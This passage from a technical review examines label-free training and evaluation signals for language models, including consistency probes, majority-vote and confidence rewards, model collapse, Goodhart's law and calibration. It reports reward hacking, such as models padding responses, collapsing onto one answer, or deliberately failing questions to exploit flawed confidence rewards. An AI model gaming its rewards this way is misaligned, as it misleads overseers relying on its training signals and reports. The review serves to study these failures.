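In a third test, on classifying texts by topic, Alice gave no opinion about the text in question. But the examples in the prompt showed her answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given, while staying fairly accurate on other topics.

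Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, without using a consistency rule. The two methods made similar predictions, so the rule seems to contribute little. Both may find the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which is sometimes that one is true and the other false.

Adding more rules of logic might exclude letter counts and random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude Alice's opinion. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each person's beliefs can be consistent without being true.

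### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a whole set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, such as "true" and "false". The mutual predictability of the set is

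$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

To compute each term, the researchers show the model all the other examples with their labels and record the probability it gives to the remaining label. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, such as "true for correct solutions". Labelling everything "true" is also an easy pattern to recognise, so the full score subtracts the number of contradictions $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

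$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

For example, two different answers to one maths problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than B, B can't be better than A.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so Wen and colleagues search step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical connection to an example that already has a label.
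3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of the two labels involved and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by an amount $\Delta$, accept it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2, which can also revisit examples that already have labels.

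The last rule lets the search escape a poor set of labels. With the paper's settings, the search starts with an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers $U$ by 2, and that chance falls to about 21% after 1,000 steps. The initial value of $\alpha$ is 50, so a contradictory pair, which the formula counts twice, lowers $U$ only as much as a 4% drop in the probability of one label would. The search therefore needs step 4 to remove contradictions.

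This search doesn't change the model's parameters, so the labels come from a fixed model, unlike the votes in reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on these labels. The table compares the accuracy of the fine-tuned models with that of models trained on other labels, and with that of CCS.

| Task | Gold labels | Crowd workers' labels | Labels from the search | CCS |
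|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | – |

On the blog posts, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the method worked even where human labels would have been unreliable. In a separate test, labels from the search produced better results than gold labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that the labels from the search better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, many of the errors in those labels would fall on examples the model would have got wrong anyway.

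They also used a larger-scale version of the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a reward model on those labels. They then used reinforcement learning with that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't measure correctness. With 5,000 examples each, human labels produced a more accurate reward model on average than the method's labels did.

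The method did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues designed a task around an arbitrary preference. They counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun", but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Nothing in the model's idea of a good poem corresponded to that rule, and the search can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Without the consistency rules, the search also sometimes gave every example the same label. This happened rarely on the misconceptions but almost always when the task was to choose the better response.

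### Harder tests

In all these tasks, the concept the researchers wanted was probably also the most prominent one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets where it wasn't. They tested CCS, PCA and a method related to Wen and colleagues' search that takes less compute. In this method, a model labels examples, then labels them again with the first labels in its prompt. Earlier work had found the resulting labels about as accurate as those from the full search.

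When the prompt said that a professor favoured one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one of the solutions had unusual punctuation. On statements by politicians, nearly all methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also tried a fix proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which normalises separate clusters of activations to remove distracting features. It didn't noticeably improve the results of CCS or PCA on the problems with a professor's opinion.

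They then mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods' predictions were about as confident for the opinions as for the maths. Another test was to pick out malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. No unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier and unrelated task, reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

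Canavan and colleagues didn't run the full search, fine-tune any models or let the models reason before answering, so their experiments don't directly show how Wen and colleagues' method would perform. But the experiments do cast doubt on whether good results on standard benchmarks would carry over to tasks where nobody can check the answers.

### Measuring inconsistency and removing it

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison between consistency as a measure and as a target. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of real events and of logically related ones. They used ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add to 1.

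They measure inconsistency by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives two opposing candidates a 60% chance each, a trader can sell a $1 bet on each for $1.20 in total and pay out at most $1. In their version, prices move as the trader bets, which makes the profit smaller. For an event with probability $p$ whose negation has probability $q$, it is

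$$-2\log\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big)$$

If a model gives probability $p$ to a statement and $q$ to its negation, the inconsistency score is zero when $p + q = 1$ and about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored at least that high on more than half of the negation pairs.

The researchers then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, for which lower is better. The table shows the correlations for questions from prediction markets and for questions based on news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

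| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase: the same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) = average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The forecasters used only eight underlying models, so these correlations are uncertain. The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they don't show whether an inconsistent forecast is more likely to be wrong than a consistent one from the same model. Part of the pattern arises because better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. The error rate on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all ten checks.

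Paleka and colleagues used consistency as a target by adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts. For each question, they also asked the model for the probability of the negation, replaced the two probabilities with the nearest consistent pair, and used the adjusted probability for the original question as the forecast. They did the same with two other consistency checks, and for some checks repeated the adjustment up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used in the adjustment, especially negation, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

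Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance and its negation 60%, which implies 40% for the event. The adjustment moves the forecast to about 35%. If the event happens, the forecast was too low by 70 points before the adjustment and is too low by 65 after it. The adjustment averages two estimates, so it can't remove an error they share. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes all three of these checks, even though its answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

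The comparison is limited, however, because the researchers adjusted for negation, paraphrase and the weighted average, which were among the poorer predictors of accuracy, and didn't try the conditional rule at the top of the table. They also adjusted the model's finished forecasts instead of training the model. They warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting better.

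### When coherence is evidence

Philosophers have long asked whether statements are more believable when they fit together. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), analysed this question with probability theory. Coherence makes statements more likely to be true only if each source has some credibility of its own and the sources are at least partly independent.

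Suppose ten people, each with a different car, are equally likely to have caused an accident. One witness names the driver and another describes the car, and both statements point to the same person. Each witness alone would be right with probability $r$, and a wrong witness picks one of the other nine at random. With probability $c$, the second witness didn't see the car and only worked it out from the first witness's statement. The probability that they are right is then

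$$\frac{r\,[c + (1-c)\,r]}{r\,[c + (1-c)\,r] + (1-r)\,[c + (1-c)(1-r)/9]}$$

| Chance that one witness is right | Independent ($c = 0$) | Half the time derived ($c = 0.5$) | Always derived ($c = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (a random guess) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 62% | 34% | 30% |
| 60% | 95% | 70% | 60% |

If the witnesses only guess, their agreement adds no evidence. If the second witness always says what the first one's answer implies, the two together provide no more evidence than the first alone. In the middle row, even partial dependence removes most of the benefit.

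Answers from a single model often meet the first condition. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why meeting it can be enough for methods like Wen and colleagues' to work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers by their joint probability under the pretrained model. On this view, choosing a coherent set favours answers that fit what the model learned in pretraining, which is useful to the extent that the pretraining data were right.

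A single model's answers fail the second condition, which requires that an error in one answer not make an error in the other more likely. Chance affects each sample separately, but all the samples depend on the same parameters. If a model has learned that 91 is prime, it will probably also answer that 91 has no divisors other than 1 and itself. Asking a different model helps only partly, since models share many errors.

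Training for consistency can strengthen this dependence. A model can earn the reward by deriving its second answer from its first, which corresponds to moving from left to right in the table. The answers are then consistent more often, but their consistency is weaker evidence that they are true.

Training for consistency can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which answers the model changes. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions about whether a number is prime and on 90% of questions about whether it has divisors other than 1 and itself. If training changes the first kind of answer to match the second, accuracy on both becomes 90%. If it changes the second to match the first, accuracy on both becomes 60%, and the consistency reward is the same.

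## Can the signal still be used to judge a model trained on it?

Training on a label-free signal can make a model more accurate but also make the signal useless for judging the model. This happens because training raises the signal on wrong answers as well as right ones, until it no longer distinguishes them.

Suppose a model answers ten questions many times each. On seven, the majority answer is right and gets 70% of the samples. On the other three, the majority answer is wrong and gets 40%, while the right answer gets 20%. Training then sharpens the model until it always gives the answer it originally gave most often. The last three rows of the table use agreement, the majority answer's share of the samples, as the model's confidence in that answer.

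| | Before training | After full sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy of single samples | 55% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority answers | 70% | 70% |
| Average agreement | 61% | 100% |
| AUROC of agreement | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Before training, a user who accepted only answers with more than 50% agreement would have had seven answers, all correct. After training, the same rule accepts all ten, including the three wrong ones, and no other threshold does better. Single samples have improved, but a user who already took majority votes gets no better answers and can no longer use agreement to tell which ones to check.

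Training slightly lowers the expected calibration error, so a researcher who reported only that number would conclude that agreement had become more trustworthy. Before training, agreement was 30 points too low on the right answers and 40 points too high on the wrong ones. It was poorly calibrated, but it ranked every right answer above every wrong one, and with some gold labels a researcher could have learned to read 70% as "right" and 40% as "wrong". After training, agreement is 100% on every question, and the best possible correction is to read it as 70% on all of them.

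### Why a higher signal doesn't prove higher accuracy

A label-free signal depends only on a model's outputs and probabilities, whereas accuracy also depends on the gold labels. Suppose the ten questions had different gold labels, so that the trained model was right on two of them instead of seven. Its outputs would be the same, so agreement would still be 100% and every other label-free score would be unchanged.

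The argument also applies to changes in the signal. If training changes a model's answer, the new answer may be a correction or a new mistake, depending on the gold label, but the signal rises by the same amount either way. To infer higher accuracy from a higher signal, a researcher must also assume that accuracy still rises with the signal.

*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and confidence in models that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems with label-free rewards. Confidence here is the average probability of the tokens in a response.

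| Model | Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 confidence | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Untrained | 60.6% | 91.1% | 13.8% | 91.1% |
| | Majority vote | 78.2% | 96.2% | 12.1% | 94.3% |
| | Self-certainty | 83.2% | 96.4% | 20.0% | 95.0% |
| | Token entropy | 79.0% | 96.7% | 14.2% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Untrained | 35.2% | 86.6% | 6.7% | 83.2% |
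| | Majority vote | 42.0% | 89.0% | 7.5% | 85.6% |
| | Self-certainty | 47.0% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 87.4% |
| | Token entropy | 31.0% | 89.9% | 5.0% | 86.5% |

Confidence rose by 2 to 6 points in all twelve comparisons with the untrained models, while changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 23. On MATH-500, training Llama on self-certainty or token entropy raised its confidence by almost the same amount, but accuracy rose by 12 points with self-certainty and fell by 4 with token entropy. Without gold labels, confidence would not have shown which of these two models had improved.

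### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen.

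The regressional variant comes from noise. A model may be confident in an answer partly because it knows the subject and partly for unrelated reasons, such as familiar wording, so selecting for confidence also selects for the unrelated reasons. If both parts vary independently and by the same amount, an answer 20 points above average in confidence will typically be only 10 points above average in its chance of being right, so selection still helps, but by less than the confidence suggests.

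In the causal variant, the signal and the goal have a common cause, but raising the signal doesn't bring about the goal. A model that knows an answer will usually repeat it, so agreement is evidence of knowledge, but making the model repeat itself doesn't give it knowledge. The padding and shortened responses described earlier raised confidence without improving the solutions.

The extremal variant concerns values outside the range where researchers observed the correlation. They measure how agreement tracks correctness in models whose sampled answers differ on many questions. Those measurements are a poor guide to a model whose answers always agree. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that self-certainty can keep rising during training while accuracy falls. In one example, the average self-certainty of a response rose from 93.74 at the best point of training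 to 101.60 at the end, when the response included repeated checks but still gave a wrong answer.

Ordinary gradient updates are enough to produce the collapses described earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant, by contrast, requires an agent with its own goals that exploits the measure.

### A source that vouches for itself

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in arguments that use a source's own output to show that the source is reliable. Jonathan Vogel calls this bootstrapping in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), where he describes a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. When the gauge reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. Together, these beliefs imply that the gauge is right this time. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank.

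Stewart Cohen generalised the worry in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002). If people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable, they could apparently use Roxanne's method to learn that it is reliable, which seems far too easy.

Majority-vote training has the same structure. The agreement rate equals the accuracy a model would have if its own majority answers were correct. In the ten-question example, training raises the model's agreement with its majority answers from 61% to 100%, but raises its accuracy against the correct answers only from 55% to 70%.

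In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compares such self-checking to buying more copies of a newspaper to confirm what the first one reported. Repeated sampling is somewhat better before training, because a second sample can reveal a random slip, though not an error that the model makes every time. Once training has made all the samples identical, comparing them can't reveal any errors.

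William Alston, in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), pointed out that arguments like Roxanne's aren't circular in the usual sense, because their conclusion isn't one of their premises. Roxanne never uses the gauge's reliability as a premise, but she depends on it whenever she accepts a reading. Alston thought such an argument could justify its conclusion if the source was in fact reliable. But a believer in crystal balls could defend them with an argument of the same form, so this kind of argument doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust.

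Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. On this view, if a model's agreement tracks correctness, a user can justifiably accept its high-agreement answers without having tested the model. A reliabilist can also reject Roxanne's conclusion about the gauge. By her method, she would call a broken gauge reliable too, so the method isn't a reliable way to assess gauges.

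This defends using a reliable signal to choose among a model's answers. It doesn't justify using the signal to certify a model trained on it, because training changes the process, and the new process may not be reliable. Training also removes the possibility of an unfavourable result. Agreement was low on three of the ten questions before training, so high agreement on the others was informative. After full sharpening, agreement is 100% on every question, whatever the gold labels are. *Checking the Checkers* makes the related point that when a reward's reference answers come from the model itself, no independent source remains that could expose the model's errors.

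### Calibration and discrimination after training

Full sharpening is an extreme case. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) studied a milder one, training a model on its own answers without selecting them by votes or confidence. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 factual questions once each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all the answers. They then tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions.

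Accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7% and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, both negligible changes. But among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so mistakes rose from about 16 to 24 in 120 answers. AUROC gives every pair of right and wrong answers the same weight, so it can hide a decline among the answers that users are most likely to trust.

The model also became overconfident by 4.9 percentage points, measured from a calibrated starting point. Self-training doesn't have to cause this. If a model trains on exact samples from its own probabilities, the expected gradient is zero:

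$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Sumit and colleagues traced the extra confidence to training on each answer twice and to a sampling method that excluded the least likely tokens. In a single run without either, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat for five rounds. Rewards for agreement or confidence disturb this stability by design, because they favour some samples over others. Overconfidence got worse when the researchers kept only the more confident half of the answers, also in a single run.

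They could undo most of the overconfidence without new gold labels. In each round, they adjusted the temperature until the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. For all but one of the training procedures they tried, this brought calibration error within 0.010 of the error they got using gold labels. But they had used gold labels to calibrate the starting model, and accuracy hardly changed during training. If accuracy had fallen by 20 points, the same adjustment would still have restored the model's original level of confidence, which would then have been too high.

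Some results suggest that label-free training can improve discrimination. With two exact samples per question, Sumit and colleagues' model reached an AUROC of 0.742, although it became underconfident. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which introduced Intuitor, found that training on self-certainty separated the self-certainty of right and wrong responses on MATH-500 more clearly than GRPO with gold labels did. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that rewarding the probability gap between the leading tokens improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

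Training can improve the signal at first and worsen it later. Suppose a right majority answer has 40% agreement and a wrong one has 15%, because the other samples are widely scattered. Under the update rule for a single question with $\beta = 1$, one full update raises these figures to 64% and 32%. The gap grows from 25 to 32 points, which makes the two answers easier to tell apart with a small number of samples. After four updates, agreement is 97% and 91%, and the gap has shrunk to 7 points. Studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the signal depending on how long they train it.

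Gold-label training can also spoil a signal. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with gold-label rewards and measured its confidence before and after it reasoned about a problem. Its pre-reasoning confidence initially predicted whether the majority answer would be right, with an average AUROC of 0.594. After training, this fell to 0.320, so the model tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to fail. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, but a user would need gold labels to know that it should be reversed.

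In the same model, confidence after reasoning became more useful for selecting responses. A vote among the most confident tenth of responses was right on 62.8% of the problems, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all responses. In the original model, this selection raised accuracy only from 46.2% to 46.4%.

Training with gold-label rewards can also leave a model with few distinct levels of confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that stated only four confidence values across an entire mathematics dataset, so a user had only a few thresholds to choose from. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO drove token entropy close to zero, while versions that kept the model nearer its starting point had calibration errors of about 0.13. Confidence can therefore lose its value in training with or without gold labels, but researchers who train with gold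 labels can also use them to detect and correct the problem.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also learn to state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a confidence $c$ with each answer and use the reward

$$r = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer matches the gold label and 0 if it doesn't. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best if it gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance.

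Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, examine what happens with other formulas. If the reward is only $-(c-z)^2$, a model with an even chance of being right can expect at most −0.25. It can get zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating no confidence in it. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. For a reward of $f(c)$ when the answer is right and $g(c)$ when it is wrong, they prove that the incentive is absent exactly when

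$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{for } 0 < c < 1$$

and $f$ is at least as large as $g$ when $c$ approaches zero. Damani and colleagues' reward meets both conditions. Doubling the penalty, so that $r = z - 2(c-z)^2$, violates the last one. The model would then do better to fail deliberately on any question where its chance of being right is below 50%. Tan and colleagues report that models did exploit flawed rewards on practical datasets.

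These rewards need gold labels to determine $z$. If a majority vote determines it instead, the model earns the maximum reward by always giving the same answer with 100% confidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues compared this substitution with their own label-free method, which rewards the model for stating a confidence that matches the share of samples that gave the same answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, which was both trained and tested on AIME 2024.

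| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 0.739 | 0.652 |
| Vote in place of gold labels | 26.7% | 0.595 | 0.574 |
| Confidence matched to answer shares | 28.3% | 0.065 | 0.856 |

With the vote as a substitute, accuracy and calibration improved but discrimination got worse, much as in the ten-question example. With answer shares, all three improved, and AUROC also rose on the other benchmarks where the researchers could measure it. But these shares came mostly from the model before training. After each pass through the questions, the stored shares moved only 1% of the way towards the current model's, so after 50 passes about 60% of the weight would still be on the starting model's answers. The model had therefore largely learned to state how often its answers agreed before training. When the researchers used current shares instead, the model came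 to give the same wrong answer to some questions almost every time, and its stated confidence in those answers approached 100%.

They also prove that their label-free loss differs from the ideal one by at most $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average gap between an answer's share and its true chance of being right. The guarantee is therefore weak when agreement is misleading. In the fully sharpened ten-question model, 100% confidence on every answer gives a loss of zero measured against agreement but 0.3 against gold labels.

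Other attempts to use agreement as a training target have had conflicting results. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.093 for agreement, but 0.432 for stated confidence trained to match it, with an AUROC of 0.443. The paper argues that trained confidence inherits the calibration of its target. Inheritance alone would have given an error near 0.09, so it can't be the whole explanation. When the target was P(True), the error was only 0.050. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found agreement to be a good target, though one version of its method improved calibration without discriminating any better than the token probabilities it started from.

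Even gold-label rewards don't reliably improve discrimination:

- *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Damani and colleagues' reward and two similar ones improved calibration but lowered AUROC as training went on.
- In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), four such rewards raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 in a model playing text games. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, with a success rate of 5.7%. The paper attributes much of the better calibration to the model learning that it usually fails.
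- *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a run of 437 steps in which stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, although the researchers had done little to tune the settings.

What a model learns from these rewards may also fail to transfer to other kinds of questions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues used Damani and colleagues' reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. AUROC rose from 0.651 to 0.866 on AMC competition problems, but only from 0.624 to 0.658 on a set of factual questions.

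### Can a second signal reveal the problem?

A researcher could train on one label-free signal and monitor another. In the long DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues, token entropy was high even though the model answered every question with 1, so monitoring entropy would have exposed the failure. Counting how many questions received the same answer would also have exposed it.

A monitor helps only if training doesn't change it along with the reward, but all signals from one model depend on the same parameters. A monitor that stays flat can also give false reassurance. In the run where the entropy of Sumit and colleagues' model stayed flat, its confidence on the multiple-choice questions still drifted 7.3 points below the calibrated level. The best signal to monitor depends on the type of failure. For instance, response length would reveal the padding that token entropy rewards encourage, but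 not a mistake shared across final answers of normal length.

Agreement measured before training could be a useful monitor. In the ten-question example, it would still separate the seven right answers from the three wrong ones after training, when the trained model's own agreement no longer could. But it is much less informative when training changes an answer. Suppose the starting model gave 18 in most samples and 24 in a few, and the trained model always gives 24. The small share of original samples that gave 24 could mean that training corrected the answer or that it introduced a mistake.

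A signal from the starting model also stops being a safe monitor once training rewards it. In the Intuitor experiments, when the reward was a self-certainty score from a frozen copy of the starting model, the trained model soon learned to exploit it.

The argument about changing the gold labels applies to any number of label-free signals together. They could all improve and still share the same error, but if one rises while another falls, a researcher has good reason to stop and investigate. To find out how useful such warnings are, researchers could record several signals in many training runs, choose a warning rule using some of the runs, and test it on the rest. They would need gold labels to count how often the rule gave a warning before accuracy fell and how often it did so when nothing was wrong.

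### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. propose using the time a model takes to collapse to predict how much it would gain from training with gold labels. They train the model on its own majority votes and count the steps until reward accuracy falls below 1%, a number they call the Model Collapse Step. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more. Three collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups. Measuring all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the gold-label training runs.

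The measure requires gold labels, although He and colleagues state that it doesn't. The training uses none, but reward accuracy compares each response's vote reward with its gold-label reward. Without gold labels, nobody can tell when reward accuracy has fallen below 1%.

Agreement can't replace reward accuracy on its own. The two rewards are equal when a right answer wins the vote or a wrong answer loses it. A reward accuracy below 1% therefore means nearly every response either matches a wrong majority or is a right answer that lost the vote. In practice, the model has become almost unanimous and almost always wrong. A researcher without gold labels can see the unanimity but not the errors. In the run on 32 questions, agreement also approached 100% while accuracy on those questions stayed high, so a rule based on agreement would have misclassified that run as a collapse.

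A combination of signs, such as unanimous votes and the same answer to most questions, might identify the step without gold labels. But it would miss models that collapse onto varied wrong answers, as Ding's small network did, and someone would have to validate it against gold labels first. Checking a few dozen labelled questions would be simpler, and would be enough to detect a fall in reward accuracy to 1%.

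## What delays or prevents the break between signal and correctness?

Most remedies end or slow training before the label-free reward stops tracking correctness. They preserve the early gains but leave the reward just as easy to exploit. Labels that the model can't change prevent one way of exploiting it. Correcting the remaining errors requires some information about which answers are right, from gold labels or an external check.

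### Stopping early or staying close to the start

Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO with gold labels, about 174 questions, to decide when to stop majority-vote training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so the stopping point was close to the best one for all of them. A set of this size is enough to detect a collapse but locates the peak only roughly, since the standard error is 3.7 points if the model answers each question once and gets 40% right. Early stopping also can't take a model beyond its peak, which in the DAPO run was well below the accuracy reached by training with gold labels.

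He and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic. They suggest that the reward pulls the model towards unanimity while the penalty pulls it back, so training swings between the two. The penalty also made little difference with confidence rewards, except that training on self-certainty didn't collapse.

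The number of updates per batch mattered more. Each batch has 64 questions, and training can update the model once on all the responses or many times on parts of them. With many updates, the later ones use rewards that describe the model as it was before the earlier ones. Training collapsed within 20 steps with one question per update, and was most stable with a single update per batch. Even the best combination of settings only postponed the collapse.

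Such adjustments can't guarantee more than a delay. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training with a fixed check that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. They prove that no correction based only on the training record (the questions, responses, rewards and parameters) is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making right answers rarer. If the accepted right answers and the accepted errors swapped places, the record would be identical, so a correction that helped before the swap would do harm after it.

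The proof assumes a fixed check, but the same swap works for majority votes, because the record of a majority-vote run doesn't depend on the gold labels either. A penalty can still work well in practice if the model's early preferences happen to be mostly right.

### Training only on the test questions

Training on majority votes has been most stable when researchers trained a model only on the questions they wanted it to answer. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 and, separately, on all of DAPO, using 40 questions per step in both runs. In the AMC run, the vote reward and the true accuracy rose and then levelled off together. Accuracy also improved on AIME 2024, which the model hadn't trained on. In the DAPO run, accuracy rose and then fell.

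Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. By the end, the model gave a single answer to nearly every question, as the reward encourages, but its accuracy stayed high. They suspect the votes became unanimous so quickly that no training signal remained, which may also explain why the small DAPO runs were stable.

A small set therefore halts the process without correcting anything. In the earlier run on 32 questions with wrong majority answers, the model kept all its mistakes. Test-time training suits cases where the user trains on a fixed batch of questions, then discards the model or restores the original. A service that kept training on new questions as users sent them would resemble the DAPO run more than the AMC run. Image classifiers that passed short tests failed in long streams for similar reasons.

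It is also unclear how small the set has to be. The limit lay between 128 and 512 questions for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but Zuo and colleagues reported large gains from training several models on all 500 questions of MATH-500. The limit probably depends on the model and how long training lasts.

The choice of starting model can make a larger difference than a KL penalty. In He and colleagues' experiments on DAPO, reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 80% throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from long worked solutions. Similar preparation delayed the collapse of a Llama model but didn't prevent it. A larger size didn't help, as Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7B version. The distilled model still deteriorated within 200 steps when researchers rewarded its confidence on programming problems.

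### Labels from a frozen model

A constant answer earns the maximum reward only if the model's own votes set the labels. Shafayat and colleagues ruled this out by computing the majority answers once, with the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and storing them. If $a_0(x)$ is the stored answer to question $x$, the average reward is

$$J_0(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_\theta(a_0(x) \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose 3% of the stored labels are 1. A model that always answers 1 then earns an average reward of 0.03, instead of the 1 it would earn with constantly updated votes, and more training can't raise that average. In the experiment, training with stored labels was much more stable than training with constantly updated votes, and the model was about as accurate.

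However, the stored labels contain the untrained model's mistakes, so a model that earns the full reward repeats all of them on the training questions. It can still do better on new questions if what it learns from the correct labels carries over and the wrong labels have little in common.

Stored labels also become less useful as the model improves. By step 20 of Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, labels from the untrained model would have delivered much less of the gold update than current votes, although they were almost as accurate. This may be because the untrained model was right mainly on easier questions. If the trained model's responses to those questions now agree, they produce no training signal.

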